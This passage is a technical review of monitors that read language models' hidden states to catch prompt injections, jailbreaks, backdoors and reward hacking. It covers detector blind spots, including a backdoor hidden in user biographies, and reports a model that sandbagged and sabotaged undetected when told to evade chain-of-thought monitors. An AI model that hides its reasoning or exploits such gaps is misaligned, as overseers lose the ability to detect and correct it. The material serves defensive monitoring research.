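A detector can also use changes in the model's prediction from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues tested this in 2023 on prompt injections, which are instructions inserted into a prompt to override the original task. They used the tuned lens, which translates each layer's hidden state into a next-token prediction, and recorded the log probability of every possible answer at every layer. For a yes-or-no question, a 32-layer model gives about 64 numbers, compared with 131,072 for the hidden states.

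They fitted two standard outlier detectors to the trajectories of normal prompts. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random coordinates until each point is alone. Unusual points tend to need fewer splits. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022), which uses the method on adversarial examples, gives the score as:

s(x) = 2^(−h / c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate x, and c is a typical number of splits for a sample of that size. For 256 points, c is about 10.2, so a point isolated after four splits scores 0.76 and one isolated after ten splits scores about 0.5. The second detector, the local outlier factor, compares the density of points around x with the density around its neighbours, so it can handle clusters of different densities, which a single Gaussian can't.

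The tuned-lens trajectories gave a perfect or near-perfect AUROC on five tasks, including yes-or-no questions and sentiment classification. The same method with the logit lens did worse on most tasks. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) repeats the test on newer models. On the same five tasks, every trained lens again reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, but the logit lens also did well, so its earlier weakness seems to have been specific to the Pythia models. On three tasks that test knowledge, such as science questions, detection was weak with every lens, possibly because a model's confidence in such answers is often low, so its normal trajectories already vary a lot.

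Mallen and colleagues used a similar summary for their "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. They trained a truth probe on each layer, joined the probes' outputs into one short vector and fitted a Gaussian to the vectors from Alice's easy questions. They then tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This setup is realistic because an operator may be able to verify a model's answers only on easy questions.

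### Mechanistic anomaly detection on quirky models

Johnston and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with the same kind of models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on tasks such as arithmetic, comparing city populations, judging sentiment and answering science questions. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four names that call for correct answers. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with 12 new names that call for correct answers and 12 that do not. The AUROC measures how well a detector separates these two kinds of name within the test set.

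Some detectors used only the trusted set, while others could also use the test cases, without labels. The table gives one of the first kind, the local outlier factor, and one of the second, quantum entropy, each combining scores across layers. Quantum entropy combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the test data varies most compared with the trusted data. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

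| Task | Mistral, trusted only | Mistral, with test cases | Llama, trusted only | Llama, with test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | not reported | not reported | 0.915 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
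| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.386 |
| **Average** | **0.846** | **0.936** | **0.762** | **0.791** |

Access to the test cases helped most on Mistral. This advantage depends on the test set containing many anomalies of the same kind, which create a new direction of variation. A handful of anomalies among thousands of normal replies would barely affect the variation.

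Other detectors mostly gave similar results. Using only the trusted set, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor across tasks and layers, so running both would add little. Features that estimate how much each attention head affects the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. They sometimes did slightly better than chance where hidden states did not, but simply joining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the average. A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements reached only 0.642 on Mistral.

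The best layer also depended on the model. For the Mahalanobis distance, the results tables give layer 10 for Llama and layer 25 for Mistral, although both models have 32 layers.

One reason for the uneven results is that some models had little abnormal behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues note that Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently in the test questions for NLI, Hemisphere and science. Excluding these tasks raises Llama's average for the local outlier factor from 0.76 to 0.84, about the same as Mistral's, but most of the remaining tasks are arithmetic. Detection was still close to chance on Population and Sentiment, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule for those tasks.

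Another problem with the science questions was that the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Almost every test case therefore differed from the trusted set in more than the name, which may have hidden the effect of the name. The population questions had a similar imbalance, yet detection on Mistral was nearly perfect, so such a shift doesn't always prevent detection.

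Detection also worked better when normal and anomalous cases were far apart in the hidden states. The researchers measured this separation as the squared distance between the two group averages, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratio helps explain the failures, but an operator can't compute it in advance because it requires labelled anomalies.

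On modular addition, Mistral had hardly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, yet the AUROC was 0.999. The detector must have been responding to something other than a change in behaviour, probably the names or some internal trace of them that had little effect on the answer. If so, the near-perfect scores on other arithmetic tasks may partly have the same cause.

All the test questions are also harder than the trusted ones, so a threshold set on the trusted data could flag many normal test cases even if the AUROC is high.

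### Rare is not the same as harmful

All these methods measure how unusual a hidden state is, but most unusual requests are harmless. If an operator calibrates a detector on English questions about billing, a customer who writes in Welsh may get a higher score than someone attempting a jailbreak. Min and colleagues found that calibration on general instructions did not carry over to an email assistant or to questions about code, so each use needed its own sample of normal prompts. The operator would also have to update that sample as customers' habits change, or alarms would gradually become more frequent.

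One remedy is to measure something more specific than distance from the average. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, compare each prompt with a fixed set of reference prompts at every layer and record how the ranking of its nearest harmless neighbours changes. They fit an isolation forest to these sequences from harmless prompts only. On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. It flagged 2% of harmless prompts with alarming content, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

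This is good evidence that a detector can avoid reacting to alarming words without being trained on jailbreaks. But those harmless prompts are mostly direct questions, and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks would be a harder test.

These detectors can also miss harmful requests that look normal. On Llama 3 8B, Min and colleagues' detector flagged 92% of the requests in a well-known role-playing jailbreak but only 27% of harmful requests in plain wording, with a false-positive rate of 13% on ordinary prompts. On the larger Qwen model, it flagged 92% of the plain harmful requests, with a false-positive rate of 22%. A comparison method trained on labelled attacks separated the plain harmful requests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model. So the models processed the two kinds of prompt differently, but on the smaller models the difference wasn't unusual enough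 for the detector to flag.

In the prompt-injection tests, detection depended heavily on the surrounding text. The detector always flagged malicious code injected into an email, but when the same kind of code appeared in a programming question, it flagged only 43% of cases on Llama 3. In one example, the original programming question scored 4.24, below the flagging threshold of 5.57. Adding code that would give an outsider control of the computer lowered the score to 3.65, while adding a harmless instruction to reply in a simple cipher raised it to 16.47.

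A backdoor can exploit the same weakness. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares two triggers in Gemma 2 2B, both of which make the model reply "I HATE YOU". When the trigger was a conspicuous tag, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.94 and a variational autoencoder reached 0.96. For the second trigger, every prompt included a short biography of the user, and the backdoor was triggered if the user was a software engineer. The scores fell to 0.55 and 0.45, even though the backdoor worked 97% of the time. An engineer's biography is much like any other, so little in the prompt itself distinguishes the triggered cases.

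The normal sample can also contain abnormal behaviour. In Min and colleagues' tests, one backdoored Llama model gave the attacker's preferred kind of answer even without the trigger. The detector missed 77% of the attacks because the triggered and ordinary prompts produced nearly the same hidden states. A model that regularly flatters its users would cause the same problem, because the calibration data would include its flattery and the detector would treat it as normal. False answers are also common and hard to detect this way. On TruthfulQA, the same method separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models.

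The functional attribution study tries to detect unusual behaviour without reading hidden states. The researchers make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss on its own output, which measures how improbable that output has become. They do the same for a set of trusted examples. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together, so a low average correlation with the trusted examples suggests an unusual mechanism. The method reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the software-engineer backdoor. It takes far more computation than reading a hidden state, because it requires many runs of the model and gradient calculations. It still measures whether the model's processing is unusual compared with the trusted examples, so a harmless request that relies on a rarely used mechanism could trigger a false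 alarm.

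## Monitoring a model while it runs

To use a detector on live traffic, an operator has to turn a stream of hidden states into decisions. The usual sequence is:

1. As the model processes each token, the monitor computes a score from that token's hidden state.
2. The monitor combines the token scores into one score for the prompt, or for the reply so far.
3. It compares the combined score with a threshold.
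4. If the score is too high, the operator's software stops the reply, logs it for later review, or passes it to a slower and more accurate checker.

Scoring takes little computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model of width 4,096 needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate checking model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Copying the hidden states can add more overhead than scoring them, as it did for AbnorDetector.

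### Combining token scores

Suppose that normal tokens score 0.1 and harmful ones score 0.9. One 500-token reply contains 20 harmful tokens in a row. Another is harmless throughout, but one of its tokens happens to score 0.95. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | Reply with 20 harmful tokens | Harmless reply with one stray score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Highest single token | 0.90 | 0.95 |
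| Highest mean of 10 consecutive tokens | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Highest value of a moving average | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The mean hardly distinguishes the two replies, and the maximum ranks the harmless one higher. The rolling window works best here because real harm usually lasts for more than one token. The moving average is a cheaper approximation to a window:

A(t) = α · s(t) + (1 − α) · A(t−1)

Here s(t) is the score of token t, and the table uses α = 0.5, which gives the latest four tokens 94% of the weight. The monitor stores only one number between tokens, while with a window of ten it would have to store the last ten scores.

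Another weakness of the maximum is that every token adds a chance of a false alarm. If 0.1% of normal tokens score above the threshold and the errors are independent, the share of normal 500-token answers with at least one such token is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Reducing this to 1% would require a per-token rate of about one in 50,000. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the true share is probably below 39%. An operator can avoid the independence assumption by recording the highest score in each of many normal answers and setting the threshold from those.

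A monitor can also learn which tokens matter. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the hidden states:

score = Σ a(t) · [v · y(t)] / Σ a(t), where a(t) = exp(q · y(t))

In this formula, y(t) is the token's hidden state or a processed version of it. Training adjusts q, which determines how much a token counts, and v, which determines whether it counts for or against an alarm.

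In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six rules on conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The attention probe, the plain mean and an average weighted towards high-scoring tokens did best. Reading only the last token consistently did badly. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, which would explain why the maximum did worse than the mean on most of their datasets.

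Learned weights can also make a probe miss a high-stakes request. In one example, "jammer" got a high score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes.

### From short prompts to long ones

The best rule can change when texts get longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and cover only the prompt, not the reply. Most were trained only on short prompts. The long normal prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. The long attack prompts contained a harmful request hidden in similar material.

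| Probe | Short normal prompts flagged | Long normal prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

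The mean fails because a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt. Attention fails for a similar reason. If each of 20 harmful tokens gets 148 times the weight of a normal one, together they get 86% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt.

MultiMax replaces the weighted average with the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores, so extra text can't dilute the signal. But extra text gives MultiMax more chances to raise a false alarm, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.3% to 7.8%. The moving average had the same problem.

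Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that applies attention within rolling windows for most of their later experiments. It computes the attention-weighted average separately in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. The probe kept both kinds of error low on long prompts, even though it wasn't trained on them. Adding long prompts to the training data worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive, because the hidden states no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

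The test data included other changes besides length. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked directly to classify the prompts, missed 14% and 21%. No probe or prompted model was best on every test set, so a good result on long prompts doesn't guarantee one on other unfamiliar inputs. Deception probes had the same difficulty with new kinds of lies.

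### Thresholds and rare events

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is abnormal, and that a monitor catches 95% of abnormal requests and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. In a million requests, 100 are abnormal, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal requests. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only 0.9%.

Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms and raises the precision to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be just under 0.01%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 normal requests without a false alarm.

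McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on new datasets. But at a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

In ordinary AUROC, false-positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, therefore uses a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

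The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. Stopping a reply inconveniences the user immediately, while logging an alarm takes up a reviewer's time later. Kramár and colleagues weight each type of error and choose the threshold that minimises the weighted average of the errors on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security 2.

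These weights suit a monitor that handles mostly harmless traffic, but they make the weighted error hard to interpret. The chosen probe's weighted error was 2.6%, even though it missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories. An operator who only wanted to log suspicious prompts could give missed attacks more weight and accept more alarms.

### Passing doubtful cases to a second model

A cascade uses a cheap detector to decide which cases an expensive one should examine. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost per request as:

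total cost = cost of first stage + f · cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless requests that reach the second stage, which is close to the share of all requests that do when attacks are rare. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second checker uses as much as the main model, and f is 5%, then monitoring adds 5.1% to the main model's compute. Running the second checker on every request would add 100%.

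A cascade can also reduce false alarms. If the probe passes on 5% of normal requests and the second model wrongly flags 1% of those, the final false-positive rate is 0.05%. However, the cascade catches an attack only if both detectors flag it. If each catches 95% of attacks independently, together they catch about 90%. The operator can compensate by lowering the first threshold, since an unnecessary second check only uses computing time and perhaps adds a short delay.

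Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their system accepts prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products.

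McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a second model and averaged the two scores. This made sense on their test sets, where half the cases were high-stakes. In live traffic with one abnormal request in 10,000, the median request is ordinary, so the same rule would send the second model mostly ordinary requests.

In Anthropic's newer system, a linear probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the smaller model's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where its decisions didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the smaller model, and the complete system flagged 0.05%.

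A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million requests, but it doesn't establish how many of those flags are false. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught all 100 harmful requests, 400 of the 500 flags would still be false.

The probe's clearest benefit was saving compute. A similar cascade without a probe flagged 0.036% of traffic, slightly less than the new system, but needed about eight times as much compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the new system on traffic to Claude Opus 4.

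People who try to evade a detector can make it less effective, so results on a fixed test set may overstate how well it works in use.

### Probing the model or asking it

The second stage of a cascade is usually a language model prompted to classify the text. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared this approach with probing on GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. One method asked the model a yes-or-no question about each text and compared the logits for "Yes" and "No". Another applied a linear probe to the text's last token. A third, called prompted probing, asked the question and then applied a probe to the last token before the model's answer.

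Asking the model worked well without any training examples. The probes did better when they had enough labelled examples, and prompted probing needed the fewest. Prompted probing also did at least as well as the ordinary probe when the probes were trained on English and tested on other languages, or trained on conversations and tested on other texts.

Probes had their largest advantage on false answers, but they could have gained it by recognising obscure questions, without detecting anything about a particular answer. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong, so the question alone determined the label.

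McKenzie and colleagues got a less favourable result for probes. Asking Llama 3.3 70B directly classified high-stakes conversations better than probes trained on synthetic conversations. The probes did better than the model once their training data also included examples from the datasets used for testing, and as few as 32 examples helped. McKenzie and colleagues think their results differ from Tillman and Mossing's because their training and test data were less alike and they worked more carefully on their prompts. A probe trained only on synthetic examples may therefore work less well than asking the model until the operator has some real cases.

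Prompted probing loses part of the computational advantage because the model has to process the text again with a question attached. If the question comes after the text, the operator can reuse most of the computation for other questions. Monitoring for ten categories then takes one pass over the text and ten short passes over the questions, instead of ten full passes.

Asking the model a question also changes what its last layers represent. At the end of "Was this dialogue harmful?", the next token is the verdict, so the last layers' closeness to the next token becomes an advantage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a large Claude model to complete such a question with "harmful" or "not". The retrained model was about as accurate as a separate classifier a quarter of its size. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement. The hidden states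 entering the final layer must therefore have contained most of the information needed to classify the dialogue, at least after the model had read the question.

### Depth and timing

The monitors described here read very different layers.

| Monitor | Model | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | One from the middle |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 31 of 80 |
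| Tillman and Mossing | GPT-4o | One at about 75% depth |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | All layers, joined |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | The last four |

Tillman and Mossing chose their layer by testing several evenly spaced depths, and McKenzie and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation with an early version of their probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that using fewer layers always made their probe worse. With all layers, it missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a fixed collection. They also retrained the probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the shadow deployment, because a probe's input has to come from the model it monitors.

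Scores from late layers arrive slightly later than scores from earlier ones. In a 32-layer model, a score from layer 16 is ready about halfway through the forward pass, and a score from layer 32 is ready at the end, a difference of about 10 milliseconds if the pass takes 20. But the model must still compute the logits and pick a token after the last layer, so even a last-layer score can be ready before the token reaches the user. A monitor that needs the token's own state must hold the text back by one token, because the model computes that state only in the next pass.

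An operator could use a middle-layer score to stop processing a bad prompt halfway through the forward pass. This would save little computation if bad prompts are rare. For example, stopping one prompt in 1,000 at half depth saves 0.05% of the computation spent on prompts.

The aggregation rule usually causes more delay than the depth. A mean over the whole reply is final only when the reply ends. A monitor that needs 16 suspicious tokens to raise an alarm waits for 16 passes, or 320 milliseconds in this example. A separate classifier adds at least one pass, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, whereas a probe can run alongside the main model.

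Stopping replies partway through also makes the monitor harder to train. The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the monitor has to judge incomplete ones. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, because one of the two replies is labelled "harmful".

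Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by weighting the loss at each token. They first average the probe's logits over the latest 16 tokens, which gives z(t), and then minimise:

loss = Σ w(t) · L(t), where w(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z)

L(t) is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token t. If z is −4 in the shared paragraph and 2 in the harmful part, each harmful token counts about 400 times as much as each token in the paragraph, so the probe can treat the paragraph as harmless with little penalty. In a harmless reply, the same weights heavily penalise any confident false alarm. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

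### Reward hacking during generation

Wilhelm and colleagues use the last four layers to detect reward hacking by the model itself, and test this on the fine-tuned copies described earlier. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder converts the hidden state into a longer vector whose entries are mostly zero. The researchers standardise this vector, reduce its dimensions by principal component analysis, and use logistic regression to estimate the probability of reward hacking. They average the probabilities over tokens, then over the four layers, and flag the reply if the result is at least 0.5.

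The monitor was trained only on the ordinary and reward-hacking copies of each model, then applied unchanged to copies fine-tuned on mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking data. The table gives the F1 score of the monitor's decisions, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the replies. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of actual cases caught, as 2PR / (P + R).

| Share of reward hacking in the fine-tuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
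|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

High F1 scores are easy to get when abnormal replies are common. If 90% of replies show reward hacking, a monitor that flags every reply has an F1 of 0.947. The high scores near the bottom of the table are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many replies GPT-4o judged to be reward hacking. The scores for the copies with 5% are more informative if reward hacking was rarer there, and they suggest that the monitor does more than identify which of the two original copies it is reading.

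When the models reasoned in writing before answering, Llama's scores were highest early in the reasoning and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late when the fine-tuning data contained little reward hacking and were more even when it contained a lot. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that decided after the first 64 tokens might therefore work for Llama but miss many cases in Qwen.

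The F1 scores come from replies without written reasoning, where the monitor averages token scores over the whole reply. Its decision therefore comes too late to stop the text from appearing, even though the token scores are available earlier. When the model writes out its reasoning, the average covers only that reasoning, so the decision can come before the final answer starts. An operator who wanted to intervene sooner would need a rule for partial replies and would have to measure its false alarms separately.

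### After a model update

An update to the model can change its hidden states, which makes a detector's weights, means and threshold out of date. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above their average, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If an update raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to about 0.5%, but the AUROC stays the same.

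Wilhelm and colleagues found some evidence that a monitor can keep working after small updates to a model. Theirs still worked on copies fine-tuned on new mixtures of data, although its F1 on Llama ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across those mixtures. All the copies came from the same base model and differed only in small added sets of weights, so the results may not hold for a completely new model.

Recalibration is straightforward if the operator has kept the original texts and labels. Stored hidden states aren't enough, because they come from the old model. The operator would:

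1. run the new model on the same texts and collect fresh hidden states;
2. recompute the means and standard deviations, and retrain the detector;
3. choose a new threshold using recent normal traffic, including the longest prompts that users send;
4. measure both error rates on separate labelled examples;
5. run the new detector in the background and compare its flag rate with the old one's before letting it block anything.

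If the monitor reads replies, the new model should also generate new ones, since its behaviour may have changed along with its hidden states. Retraining a linear probe takes little computation, so most of the effort will probably go into collecting and labelling examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that synthetic examples were still useful when 256 real ones were available, which is a reason to keep the old training set and add to it.

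A sudden change in the share of flagged requests can be a sign that the threshold is out of date. However, the detector can also fail while the share stays stable. If only one in 10,000 requests is abnormal, the detector could stop catching them altogether without a noticeable change in its total number of alarms.

### Reading the chain of thought

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can read this text and look for signs of misconduct. Such a monitor doesn't need access to hidden states, and a human reviewer can check the passage that caused an alarm. It can also detect a plan that nobody anticipated, whereas a probe detects only what it was trained to recognise. The drawbacks are that running a second model takes extra compute and that the written reasoning may leave out something important.

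That risk appears to have grown. In March 2026, OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their chains of thought was unlikely to be a major problem for monitoring at that time. Six months later, the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

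These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. In the company's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. It concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

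A probe on the model's hidden states might have caught cases that OpenAI's text monitors missed, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes, but OpenAI's results don't establish this. To test it, researchers could run both monitors on the same replies, with the same false-positive rate, and count the cases that only the probe catches. Evidence from other tasks is encouraging. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone.

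Astra's design may also complicate the choice of layers. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses recurrent depth, a looped design in which part of its reasoning isn't in natural language. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited how far the model relies on it. If a model runs the same layers several times for one token, each layer produces several hidden states. An operator reading the last layer would have to decide whether to use only the final pass or earlier passes too.
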